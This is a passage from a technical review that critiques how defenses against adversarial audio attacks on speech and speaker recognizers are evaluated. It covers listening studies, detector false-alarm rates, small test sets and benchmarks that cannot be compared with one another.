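Another problem is that the attack multiplies the gradient by M, so a component that the filter deletes has a gradient of zero. Suppose a component is at 35 dB, the filter deletes everything up to 40 dB, and the attack would benefit from having the component at 45 dB. The attack won't raise it because its gradient is zero, which is also why a gradient attack never moves a sample that rounding holds in place. Raising Φ deletes more components and leaves the attack fewer to change. A BPDA attack could ignore M on the backward pass and push the deleted components above the threshold.

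The attack's success rate of zero at Φ = 14 strongly suggests a weakness in the attack. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the recording with someone saying the target sentence, as Eisenhofer and colleagues point out. Dompteur's WER on clean speech at that setting was 7.83%, so it would usually have transcribed the sentence correctly, and the zero success rate can't be a property of the defense. They acknowledge that other attack strategies might work, but they recommend a Φ of at least 12, where the evidence depends most on the attack's failures.

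Dompteur's filter also doesn't guarantee that a successful perturbation is audible, because it keeps or deletes whole components. Suppose the speech is at 60 dB in one component, the threshold is 40 dB, and the attacker adds a perturbation of 35 dB there. The total stays close to 60 dB, so the filter keeps the component, including the perturbation. The perturbation changes the amplitude by up to 6%, although it is inaudible according to the masking model. Eisenhofer and colleagues ran the original attack with masking against Dompteur, and it never succeeded. But their adaptive attack, which takes the filter into account, does not try to keep its noise below the threshold. An attack that took the filter into account and also kept its noise below the threshold would be a better test of whether Dompteur forces perturbations to be audible.

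The amount of noise also depends on the attacker's target sentence. The one used here was easy, with about 4.8 speech sounds per second of audio. In a separate test, the noise needed increased with the density of speech sounds, up to about 12 per second. Narrowing the frequency range barely changed the noise level because the attacker used the frequencies that remained. The attack did fail more often with the narrowest ranges.

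### Asking listeners

Eisenhofer and colleagues treat segmental SNR as only a rough guide to what people hear. In their results at Φ = 12, it averaged −12 dB for recordings of birds and 2 dB for music, although the absolute amount of noise was similar and the clips sounded similarly distorted. They therefore ran an online listening study with 355 people.

Each participant heard six versions of a recording and rated the quality of each from 0 to 100. One was the original, one was a deliberately noisier version called the anchor, and four were adversarial examples, one made for Kaldi and three for Dompteur with Φ at 0, 6 and 12. There were two recordings each of speech, music and birdsong, chosen because their perturbations at Φ = 12 were the quietest. That choice favors the attacker, but the test included only two speech recordings.

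The ratings differed strongly between the six versions, and Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that Dompteur makes attacks clearly noticeable. This is hard to dispute for Φ = 12, where the noise had far more energy than the speech. But the statistical test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it only tests whether the six ratings differ at all, and the six include the clean original and the anchor. Eisenhofer and colleagues had already excluded everyone who couldn't tell those two apart, so a significant result was almost guaranteed. Showing that Dompteur makes attacks more audible would require comparing its adversarial examples directly with Kaldi's.

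Listeners can notice a perturbation more easily when they can compare the adversarial recording with the original, which a victim can't do. A side-by-side test is therefore a suitable way to test a claim that an attack is imperceptible. But because it makes attacks easier to hear than they would be in practice, researchers who claim that attacks on their defense are audible should instead play single clips to people who are not expecting an attack.

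The result also depends on how the question is worded. Qin and colleagues asked listeners about their masked recordings in three ways. Listeners heard noise in 83% of the recordings, picked out the original in a pair 89% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and said the two recordings in a pair were different 71% of the time. A paper could honestly report any of these figures as the share of people who noticed the attack.

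Listening tests also need some pairs of identical recordings as a control. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) gave each of 35 participants 30 pairs, nine of which contained two identical recordings. When people report a difference in 20% of the adversarial pairs, they are probably guessing if they also report one in 20% of the identical pairs. If they never report one in the identical pairs, they can hear 20% of the attacks.

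How a listening study is run can also affect participants' answers. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) sensibly tested single clips, pairs and transcription separately, but its 25 participants were colleagues and friends, and the online player showed them each clip's waveform. Abdullah and colleagues note that most listening studies ignore age, first language, hearing range, equipment and background noise.

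Even a perturbation that everyone hears may not seem like an attack. *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers* (2019) describes perturbations that sound like birds chirping, which made a speech-command classifier label recordings of "yes" and "no" as "stop". When 25 people wrote down the words they heard, their answers suggested that the chirping had little effect on what they understood. The chirping would count as a large perturbation on a measure of noise, but a listener would probably assume it came from real birds nearby.

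*SirenAttack* (2019) tested this distinction. Each participant listened to 20 ordinary and 20 adversarial commands and said whether anything sounded abnormal. Those who heard noise then said whether they thought it came from the device, the recording or something else. No one heard the attacker's word in an adversarial clip. The argument from audibility requires that listeners become suspicious, and a defender could use the same questions to test whether they do. In many applications, no one is listening. When a platform transcribes uploads to filter them, for example, audible noise helps the defense only if the software looks for it.

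Only a few studies have checked the measures against human ratings. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023) compared six existing measures for attacks on speaker recognition, including the largest change, the norm and an equivalent of the SNR. For noise, ratings rose steadily as the perturbation became quieter, so the SNR can reasonably rank two versions of the same noise. This result doesn't show that the SNR can compare noise with music, and earlier researchers had used different quality measures for different kinds of perturbation.

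*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) made the largest of these comparisons. It applied six kinds of perturbation to clips from 1,000 pieces of music, and 200 volunteers rated the resulting 18,000 pairs at least five times each. It found existing measures inadequate and therefore argued for a new one based on human judgments. Nobody seems to have collected as many ratings for attacks on speech recognizers.

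### Changing speech without adding noise

Most defenses assume that the attacker adds a small waveform to the speech. The Kenansville attack, named after *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, removes parts of the speech instead. It breaks the recording into its frequency components and deletes the weakest ones. People barely notice the loss, but recognizers often rely on those components. The attack needs no gradient, but the attacker can only cause errors, not choose the output.

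One can still calculate an SNR for the Kenansville attack by treating the part of the sound it deletes as the perturbation. If the components of a sound have energies of 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1, deleting the last two removes 1% of the energy, which gives an SNR of 20 dB. But missing detail sounds different from added hiss at the same SNR. When Olivier and Raj tested the attack, it had little effect at SNRs above 20 dB, and below that people could easily hear the damage. They suggest that it may work better on poor recordings, since the examples released with the attack were of lower quality than their own test recordings. Kenansville was meant to be a stealthy alternative to adding noise, but it does not seem to be one, at least on clean speech.

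A recent attack goes further and generates the speech again from scratch. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, start with WavLM, a network that turns speech into features describing its sounds. They change the features slightly and pass them to a vocoder, a network that produces a new waveform:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|}{\|E(x)\|} \le 0.1$$

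Here E is the feature network, V is the vocoder, and the norm of the change is at most a tenth of the norm of the features. The attack searches for a change that makes the correct transcript unlikely, with penalties for jitter in the features and for extra energy at high frequencies.

A limit on changes to the waveform is a poor measure of whether listeners can hear an attack that resynthesizes the recording, because the new recording can sound the same as the original without matching it sample by sample. For example, a half-millisecond delay is too short to hear, but it gives a 1,000 Hz tone an SNR of −6 dB because the difference between the two recordings has twice the amplitude of the tone itself.

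Liao and colleagues made their adversarial recordings using the small version of Whisper and tested them on defended versions without adapting the attack. The table shows some of their LibriSpeech results. For comparison, it includes VMI-FGSM, a relative of PGD and the strongest of their waveform attacks against adversarial training.

| System | WER, clean speech | WER, PGD | WER, VMI-FGSM | WER, feature attack |
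|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Whisper | 5% | 61% | 79% | 75% |
| Adversarial training (four versions) | 6% | 8–10% | 30–39% | 67–71% |
| WaveGuard | 7% | 15% | 55% | 57% |
| AudioPure | 6% | 8% | 42% | 71% |

The feature attack was slightly weaker than VMI-FGSM on the undefended recognizer and much stronger against adversarial training and AudioPure. The new recordings fall outside the set covered by a claim about small additive perturbations, so they do not refute such a claim, but they show that the set excludes changes that matter in practice. WaveGuard is a detector, and WER does not measure how many of these recordings it would have flagged.

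The comparison between attacks also depends on how loud or distorted each was allowed to be. Liao and colleagues say that matching norms across such different attacks would be meaningless, so they used three networks that predict speech quality without the original for comparison (DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS). For each attack, they discarded settings that scored below 2.5 on any of the three and chose the most effective of the rest. This is more sensible than comparing norms, but one attack can still sound much worse than another. Clean speech scored between 3.1 and 3.8, and their own attack lowered each score by less than 0.2.

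Ten volunteers provided more direct evidence. They judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable, found no significant distortion in 92% of the adversarial clips played alone, and transcribed the recordings with a WER of 5.5%. The WER is especially useful because it shows that the words were preserved, which a quality score can't show, since a vocoder could produce a clean recording of the wrong sentence. Resynthesis alone doesn't explain the recognizer's errors, since its WER was only 6.6% when Liao and colleagues removed the attack's main objective. The 86% and 92% are harder to interpret because the paper describes no identical pairs or clean clips, which would show how often the volunteers reported a problem by mistake.

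Researchers who study image classifiers face a similar problem, because shifting a photograph by one pixel can change nearly every pixel value even though the picture looks the same. Some researchers have therefore replaced the pixel limit with a limit on the distance between the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, hoping to track human vision more closely. *FoolHD* (2020), an attack on speaker identification, used a similar audio measure alongside PESQ. A network trained on people's judgments of pairs of recordings turns each recording into a list of features, and the measure adds up the differences between the two lists. It ranges from 0 for identical recordings to about 5 for speech compared with random noise.

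A learned measure can be attacked. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* showed that small perturbations can greatly change a network's quality scores, and that adversarial training reduced the errors by more than half without removing them. An attack that minimizes a learned distance may therefore find recordings that are close by that measure but sound different to a person. A norm is much cruder, but an attacker can't make it give a wrong value. Evaluators who use a learned measure should keep it out of the attack's objective, or check with listeners that small distances still correspond to similar sounds.

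## Detector scores, errors on clean speech and small test sets

Almost all the audio a voice assistant receives is ordinary speech, so a defense that stops every attack is still of little use if it rejects or garbles too many genuine commands. Papers often test for this on only about a hundred recordings.

### One attack in 100,000 commands

Suppose one command in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary commands. Ten million commands then contain 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags about 100,000 ordinary commands, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. If π is the share of commands that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct, called the precision, is

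$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only a small share of clean recordings. A test set in which half the recordings are attacks doesn't show this. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) used such a set, with 900 attacks and 900 ordinary one-word commands. Its best detector passes each command through six transforms and raises an alarm if at least two of them change the recognizer's answer. The detector caught 91.2% of the attacks, and 93.5% of its alarms were correct (its precision), which implies that it wrongly flagged about 6.3% of the ordinary commands. If one command in 100,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 7,000 would be correct.

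One study ranked its detectors by F1 score, which gives precision and detection rate equal weight. The speech codec Speex was the best single transform, and a band-pass filter came last because it caught only 40.6% of attacks. But the filter wrongly flagged only about 1% of ordinary commands, compared with about 6% for Speex, so an operator who rarely sees an attack might well prefer the filter.

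No one knows how often people attack voice assistants, and some false alarms do little harm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who gives 20 commands a day would trigger a false alarm about every five days, which may be tolerable if the device only asks them to repeat the command. The same rate would overwhelm a team that had to investigate every alarm. For half of the alarms in the first example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000.

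### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above every ordinary recording and the other 10% below every ordinary recording. Detector B scores every attack above 90% of ordinary recordings but below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. A can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms, while B has to flag 10% of ordinary recordings before it catches any attacks.

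Evaluators should therefore report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate low enough for the intended use. Some work on speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the person claimed, already does this. *MDD* (2025) reports detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates, using 1,000 clean recordings and an adversarial version of each. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) sets its thresholds using only clean speech, then applies them to attacks.

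Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many ordinary recordings. With only 100, one false alarm is a rate of 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 recordings without a false alarm. This is manageable because the evaluator doesn't have to attack these recordings. Pizarro and colleagues report that PVP, the detector that compares transcripts across number formats, takes 0.08 seconds per recording, so 300,000 would take less than seven hours on one GPU.

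An AUROC below 0.5 means that attacks tend to get more normal scores than ordinary speech does. Under adaptive attack, PVP's AUROC was 0.47 to 0.48. Each attack produced the same sentence in all three formats, so each scored exactly zero. If ties count as half, these AUROCs imply that 4% to 6% of the ordinary recordings scored above zero. Any threshold that caught the attacks would also reject the other 94% to 96%, which also scored zero.

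A value far below 0.5, like the 0.11 for quantization in WaveGuard, shows that the attacker made the two transcripts agree more closely than necessary. The defender could reverse the rule and reject recordings whose transcripts agree too well, which would turn 0.11 into 0.89. But the attacker could respond by allowing a typical amount of disagreement, and might need less noise to do so.

### The price on ordinary speech

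Defenses that alter the audio or the model may add transcription errors even when nobody is attacking. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* measures these added errors for DeepSpeech2 on LibriSpeech's full clean test set and on the first 100 recordings in it, which are also the ones attacked. The trained defense uses fine-tuning, and the off-the-shelf one uses a noise-reduction filter.

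| System | Added noise (standard deviation) | WER, full test set | WER, first 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 9.7% | 8% |
| Trained defense | 0.01 | 9% | 11% |
| Trained defense | 0.02 | 12% | 14% |
| Off-the-shelf defense | 0.01 | 14% | 17% |
| Off-the-shelf defense | 0.02 | 26% | 31% |

At the higher noise level, the trained defense adds 2 points to the WER on the full set and 6 points on the first 100 recordings. At the lower level, it raises the WER on one set but not on the other. The off-the-shelf defense causes many more errors. At the higher level, it forced the targeted attack to use 3 dB more noise than the trained defense did, but it also got 17 more words wrong in every 100 on the recordings used for that attack. The increase in errors depends on the recognizer too, since the off-the-shelf defense raised a transformer's WER from 5.7% to 15% on the full set.

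WER can understate how much a defense harms voice commands, where one wrong word may make the whole command fail. In tests by Pizarro and colleagues, choosing a number format at random raised one recurrent model's WER from 2.9% to 3.8%, but raised the share of sentences with at least one error from 32% to 41%.

Detectors can also appear to improve accuracy on ordinary speech by rejecting difficult recordings. In the experiment by Rajaratnam and colleagues, the recognizer was right on 90.3% of all ordinary commands and 92.7% of those the detector accepted. It was right on only 40.4% of the ordinary commands that the detector wrongly flagged.

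### Accents, noise and short commands

These false alarms suggest that the detector partly measures how hard a recording is to recognize. A transform is more likely to change the recognizer's output when the recognizer was already unsure, whatever the reason. If a recognizer makes more errors on recordings with a particular accent or kitchen noise, such a detector will probably raise more false alarms on them than on audiobooks.

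How much a transform raises the error rate on clean speech also varies between datasets. In tests by Yang and colleagues, halving the sampling rate and then restoring it nearly quadrupled the word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech, which contains audiobooks, but raised it by only 13% on Common Voice, which contains volunteers' recordings. Quantization raised it by 13% on LibriSpeech and 56% on Common Voice. Their autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the audio, raised WER from 12.4% to 30.0% on LibriSpeech and from 27.5% to 57.6% on Common Voice, so testing on LibriSpeech alone would not have shown how poorly it performs on volunteers' recordings.

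Short commands make transcript comparisons less stable. Suppose a detector rejects a recording when the character error rate (CER) between two transcripts exceeds 40%. If "on" becomes "in", the CER is 50% and the detector rejects the command. A 35-character sentence could have 14 wrong characters and still pass.

Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023), in *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, measured how often two defenses reject ordinary one-word commands from different groups of speakers. Neural rejection rejects recordings whose internal features are too unlike those of the training data. Randomized smoothing, in the version they tested, classifies noisy copies of a recording and abstains when no word has a clear lead. They averaged each group's false-rejection rate over a range of thresholds and took the largest difference between groups.

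| Speakers grouped by | Gap, neural rejection | Gap, smoothing with few copies | Gap, smoothing with many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent | 0.273 | 0.178 | 0.003 |
| Age | 0.101 | 0.119 | 0.004 |
| Gender | 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.002 |

With neural rejection, the average false-rejection rates of two accent groups differed by 27 percentage points. The amount of training data for an accent barely correlated with its rejection rate, so collecting more recordings might not close the gap.

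Richards and colleagues recommend smoothing because its gaps nearly disappear with enough noisy copies. But more copies make the vote clearer without making it more accurate. Suppose the recognizer transcribes one speaker's "nine" as "five" in 60% of the copies and as "nine" in the rest. With ten copies the system will usually abstain, and with 10,000 it will confidently output "five", replacing a false rejection with the wrong word. A fair comparison would also report each group's error rate and set both defenses to catch the same share of attacks.

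Their experiment did not cover full sentences, and nobody seems to have published a similar breakdown for a defended transcription system. Results can also mislead if evaluators play attacks through a loudspeaker but use clean files for ordinary speech, because a detector may learn to recognize the room's background noise instead of the attack. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) avoids this by playing and re-recording the ordinary speech too.

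### What a hundred recordings can show

If an attack fails on all 100 recordings in a test, its true success rate on similar recordings may still be about 3%. If the success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is about 2.95%. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in n attempts puts an upper limit of 3/n on the success rate with 95% confidence, so 1,000 failed attempts with no successes would lower the limit to 0.3%.

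This interval accounts only for chance variation in which recordings were tested. It doesn't account for a better attack, which might succeed on all 100.

Small test sets also make partial successes and detector scores uncertain. Yang and colleagues report that an adaptive attack worked 2% of the time, but this was one recording in 50, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Pizarro and colleagues tested each model with 100 adaptive attacks and 100 ordinary recordings. With samples of that size, an AUROC of 0.69 has a margin of error of about 0.07, by a standard approximation. That is too uncertain to rank DistriBlock (about 0.69) above the joint-score hybrid (about 0.63) on any one model.

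Any detection study with few examples has this problem, but it is worse for speech. Attacks on full transcriptions are slow, which is why Olivier and Raj attacked only 100 recordings, and those recordings may come from very few people. LibriSpeech's clean test set has 40 speakers with about 65 recordings each, so the first 100 files in speaker order would cover only two or three voices. *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021) also used the first 100. If a defense works better for some voices than others, 100 recordings of three people are much weaker evidence than one recording each of 100 people. A random sample of the same size, spread across speakers, would take no longer to attack.

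### Tuned thresholds and missing recordings

An evaluator who tries many settings on the test attacks and reports the best one will usually overstate the detector's performance. If ten settings all have a true AUROC of 0.90 and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.02, the best of the ten will score about 0.93 on average. Yang and colleagues highlight an AUROC of 0.969 for temporal dependency, the detector that compares a partial transcript with the full one. They tried several cut points and measures, and got this score by cutting the clip at four fifths and using CER. Cutting at one half and using WER gave about 0.93. Their results did not vary much between cut points, so the overstatement is probably small, but a separate set of recordings would have removed the doubt.

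A detection threshold chosen using one attack may fail on another, even if it is tested on separate recordings. Rajaratnam and colleagues chose their voting threshold on 900 adversarial recordings and tested it on 900 others, which is good practice, but the same genetic algorithm produced all 1,800.

Setting the threshold on ordinary speech alone avoids tuning to a particular attack, but the false alarm rate can be higher than expected if the scores are not normally distributed. Pizarro and colleagues fit a normal distribution to PVP's scores on 200 ordinary recordings. For one CTC model, the mean was 0.17 percentage points and the standard deviation was 1.75. Scores cannot be negative, so with a standard deviation about ten times the mean, the real distribution must be far from normal. For example, 198 scores of zero and two of 17.5 would give nearly the same mean and standard deviation.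 A threshold three standard deviations above the mean would produce about one false alarm in 740 recordings if the scores were normal, but in this example it produces one in 100. This does not affect their AUROC, but anyone who deploys the detector has to pick a threshold.

Evaluators can also improve a detector's score by leaving recordings out. *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* describes a detector that adds random noise and checks whether the transcript changes. Before testing it on one-word commands, the researchers deleted mislabeled clips, which is reasonable, but also very quiet ones. Noise is most likely to change the transcript of quiet speech, so deleting the quiet clips probably removed some false alarms.

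Variable length makes exclusions a bigger problem for speech than for images, which a classifier can resize to a standard shape. Yang and colleagues left one-second commands out of their detection test because such clips have little temporal structure to check. Pizarro and colleagues found that the temporal dependency detector failed completely on recordings of one or two words and excluded those recordings from the comparison. They disclose the exclusion, but the AUROC they report for the detector applies only to longer speech.

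A deployed detector has to accept or reject short commands such as "stop" or "call mom". If it accepts every short recording, an attacker can evade it by using short recordings. If it rejects them all and they make up a fifth of ordinary commands, its false-alarm rate is at least 20%.

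## Why published speech defenses cannot be compared

Published defenses are usually scored with different recognizers, recordings, attacks and measures of loudness, so an operator choosing between two of them usually can't rely on which has the better score. Abdullah and colleagues found in 2020 that researchers studying voice attacks made widely different assumptions about what the attacker can do, and left some of them unstated. The assumptions in papers on defenses vary just as much.

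Running the same test on two defenses wouldn't make them fully comparable, because accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on a defense's worst-case accuracy. If defense A keeps 60% accuracy under some attack and defense B keeps 40%, their worst-case accuracies could be 10% and 35%. A fair comparison needs equal settings and an attack that is about equally good at finding each defense's weaknesses.

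### Seven defenses side by side

The table shows how researchers tested seven defenses for full transcriptions. Six appear in earlier sections. *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2021) presents the other. This defense uses a network trained to generate spectrograms of ordinary speech, searches for the generated spectrogram closest to the suspect recording's, and turns that back into audio.

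| Defense | Recognizer | Recordings | Attacker's goal | Measure of size or quality | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal dependency, 2018 | DeepSpeech | 50 | Chosen phrase | Peak, in dB | Three adaptive |
| WaveGuard, 2021 | DeepSpeech | 100, Common Voice | Chosen phrase | Largest sample change | Adaptive |
| Sequential smoothing, 2021 | DeepSpeech2 | 100, LibriSpeech | Any error, or chosen sentence | SNR | Adaptive |
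| Dompteur, 2021 | Kaldi | 50 | One fixed phrase | Segmental SNR | Adaptive |
| Sobolev defense, 2021 | DeepSpeech, Kaldi, Lingvo | About 10,000 set aside, Common Voice and LibriSpeech | Ten chosen phrases, five random ones | Four quality scores, taken after the defense | Six existing attacks |
| PVP, 2026 | Three German CTC models | 100 per model | Chosen sentence | Segmental SNR | Adaptive |
| Neural codecs, 2026 | Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 | 500, LibriSpeech | Any error | Largest sample change | Two adaptive |

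No two of the seven defenses were tested on the same recognizer with the same attack goal and measure. Temporal dependency and WaveGuard come closest, since both papers test attacks that try to make DeepSpeech transcribe a phrase the attacker chose. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked temporal dependency and used the same measure as WaveGuard. By that measure, temporal dependency and WaveGuard's filter each forced the attacker to make the perturbation about 1 dB louder, and WaveGuard's quantization forced an increase of 8.5 dB.

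Quantization probably hinders the attacker more than temporal dependency does, but the two studies' results differ by 6 dB even for the undefended recognizer, where the largest change was 41 in one and 81 in the other. Part of this gap may come from comparing a median with a mean, and the rest from different recordings, phrases or searches. A difference of a few decibels between the two defenses would therefore mean very little. The attack also succeeded against temporal dependency every time, but against quantization on only 81% of clips.

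The number of attack steps also varies. The untargeted attack on sequential smoothing took 50 steps, the attacks on neural codecs 100, the attack on PVP 1,000 and the attack on WaveGuard 5,000. These counts aren't directly comparable either, because each step against smoothing used the average of 16 gradients, for a total of 800 gradient computations.

Even when two studies use the same measure, their limits on the attack may not be comparable, because their recordings can differ in loudness. Prescott and colleagues scaled each recording so that its loudest sample was 1 before they attacked it, which puts their limit of 0.005 at 46 dB below the peak of the speech. The recordings in the WaveGuard study peaked at about 0.45. On those, the same limit would be only 39 dB below the peak, so the attacker could use more than twice as much noise relative to the speech.

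### The recognizer and the attack change the ranking

Prescott and colleagues tested the same defenses on two recognizers, and their results show how much the choice of recognizer can matter. The table gives the word error rate (WER) on 1,000 recordings under fixed PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.001.

| Defense | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 10% |
| MP3 | 20% | 18% |
| Opus | 19% | 17% |
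| Mimi (neural codec) | 9% | 5% |

MP3 compression roughly halved Whisper's error rate but raised wav2vec 2.0's from 10% to 18%, so whether MP3 looks like a useful defense depends on which model is tested. Wav2vec 2.0's error rate probably rose because the compression was severe (8 kbps) and did more harm than the attack had.

Prescott and colleagues did two things that other evaluations could copy. They drew recordings about evenly from all speakers, and they ran a control with random noise under the same limits as the attack. At a limit of 0.005, random noise left Whisper's WER at 5.5%, while PGD raised it to 77%. Without this control, a defense that only handles random noise could be mistaken for a defense against attacks.

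The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. In their 2022 comparison, Olivier and Raj used existing models, most of them trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech, and ran each attack with the same number of steps on every model. The table shows four of the models under the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack and the untargeted genetic attack, which they ran at an average of 20 dB. LSTM is the kind of recurrent network they used.

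| Recognizer | Carlini–Wagner success | SNR of that attack | WER under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB | 25% |
| LSTM with CTC | 91% | 23 dB | 24% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB | 22% |
| Transformer with CTC | 100% | 40 dB | 21% |

The LSTM encoder-decoder was by far the most robust model against the targeted attack. The attack failed a third of the time, even with a perturbation about 14 times as large, relative to the speech, as the one used against the Transformer encoder-decoder. The ranking of the two families reversed under untargeted PGD, where the LSTMs made more errors than the Transformers at the same SNR. The genetic attack gave the same ranking as PGD, though the differences were small.

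Both results could be true, since a recognizer may be easy to push into errors but hard to make output a particular sentence. But the targeted attack may also have searched badly on LSTMs. Olivier and Raj say the result is hard to explain, but they suspect that encoder-decoders look more robust than CTC models under PGD because encoder-decoders are deeper, which obscures the gradient. The success of Carlini–Wagner against the Transformer encoder-decoder supports this.

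Olivier and Raj kept the attack settings constant across models, but this did not make the attack equally strong against each one. They later had to adjust the Carlini–Wagner attack for Whisper, and someone would have to try adjusting it for the LSTMs too before concluding that those models resist targeted attacks.

A defense's results can also depend on how the speech recognizer was trained. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) compares four architectures, each trained in three ways: with background noise, reverberation and speed changes; with speed changes only; and with no augmentation. Noise augmentation improved both adversarial robustness and accuracy on noisy speech. If one paper tests its defense on a recognizer trained on noisy audio and another uses a recognizer trained on clean audiobooks, some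 of the difference between their results may come from the training rather than the defenses.

### What the shared tools fix

Several groups have released software to make evaluations more uniform. Olivier and Raj's package, robust_speech, builds on the SpeechBrain toolkit and includes the attacks from their comparison, so different groups can run the same code against the same pretrained models. But evaluators still have to design the adaptive part of an attack, and the package has no rules for which tests a defense must pass.

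*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) standardizes the test conditions. It covers 114 scenarios, including echo, accents and pitch changes. Its attacks are of two kinds. One uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to compute a separate perturbation for each recording, and the other uses a single perturbation that works on many recordings. Both use signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 dB.

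The benchmark's main robustness score is the WER in a scenario minus the WER on clean speech. This works for comparing recognizers but can favor a bad defense. Suppose a recognizer has a WER of 5% on clean speech and 60% under attack, a degradation of 55 points. A defense that raises these figures to 15% and 65% reduces the degradation to 50 points, so it looks more robust even though it makes the recognizer worse in both conditions. The benchmark also reports plain WER, which would reveal this.

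Shah and colleagues published most of their altered recordings but not the adversarial ones, because the attack has to be computed separately for each recognizer. They are right to leave these out, since a downloadable set would be a fixed attack, but the omission leaves the hardest part of the evaluation the least standardized. The Hugging Face page for *speech_robust_bench_public* lists nine subsets, none labeled adversarial, so someone who uses only the downloaded data will not test against an attacker.

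For speaker recognition, Chen and colleagues released a platform called SpeakerGuard alongside their study of 22 transforms. Researchers had by then proposed five transforms and two forms of adversarial training for these systems, but had tested them on different models, tasks and datasets, against only a few attacks that were not adapted to the defense. SpeakerGuard puts models, data, attacks and defenses in one place, and includes adaptive techniques such as BPDA and EOT, which give it an advantage over a collection of fixed attacks. But its tests are only as good as those techniques. The identity function was a poor stand-in for constant-rate codecs in BPDA, so a platform that uses it by default will make such codecs look stronger than they are. *AS2T* (2022), an attack on speaker recognition, cites another platform for the same field, SEC4SR.

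Armory had the most resources behind it. It came out of GARD, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, and DARPA (2021) described it as a way to test defenses against known attacks. Its speech test uses DeepSpeech2, and its speaker test uses 40 LibriSpeech speakers. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* shows how a shared test bed can still produce numbers that are hard to interpret. These are some of its WER figures for the undefended recognizer.

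| Attack | 20 dB | 30 dB | 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, one channel | 46% | 46% | 33% |
| Targeted PGD, one channel | 103% | 102% | 88% |
| Untargeted PGD, several channels | 96% | 59% | 38% |

All of these figures measure distance from the correct text. The untargeted attack is designed to maximize that distance, yet the targeted attack produced more than twice as many errors. On one channel, the untargeted attack also did no better when its limit was loosened from 30 to 20 dB, which allows a perturbation about three times as large. Both results suggest that the untargeted attack got stuck, so a defense compared with the 46% baseline could look much better than it is.

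Scoring the targeted attack against the correct text also doesn't show whether the recognizer ever output the attacker's phrase. Elsewhere in the same document, the WER under a psychoacoustic attack falls from 63% to 11% as the number of steps rises from 100 to 400. A longer attack should do better, so these figures presumably measure distance from the target. If so, a low number in the WER column means that the psychoacoustic attack succeeded but that the first attack failed. The psychoacoustic attack has no result for the defended recognizer because the attack and the defense were incompatible.

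A later version of Armory improved the definition of success. It changed a few key words in the original transcript to create a target with the opposite meaning, such as "good" to "bad", and measured how often the output contradicted the original. At 40 dB, this happened for 53% of recordings without a defense and 34% with one.

Armory's speech tests no longer seem to be under development. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* entry, developers last changed the original code in January 2024, and a notice directs everyone outside GARD to a successor. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* entry listed 73 code changes to that successor over the preceding year, but the successor's documentation describes image classification and object detection and doesn't mention speech recognition.

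The other tools have not become standard either. In their 2026 codec study, Prescott and colleagues cite the paper behind SpeakerGuard as earlier work on compression, but do not cite robust_speech, Speech Robust Bench or Armory. Newer benchmarks tend to address a different problem. According to Voice AI Space, WildASR tests audio-language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini on real human speech in four languages and measures, among other things, how often they invent words that nobody spoke. A model could do well on these tests and still fail against an attacker searching for a perturbation.

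### How image researchers rank defenses

Image classifiers have had a shared leaderboard, RobustBench, since 2020. It fixes the dataset and the limit on the perturbation, for instance 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, and runs AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, on each submitted model. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the classifier's answer, and one, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. The defense fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. The attacks need no tuning, so a defender can't weaken them by choosing poor settings.

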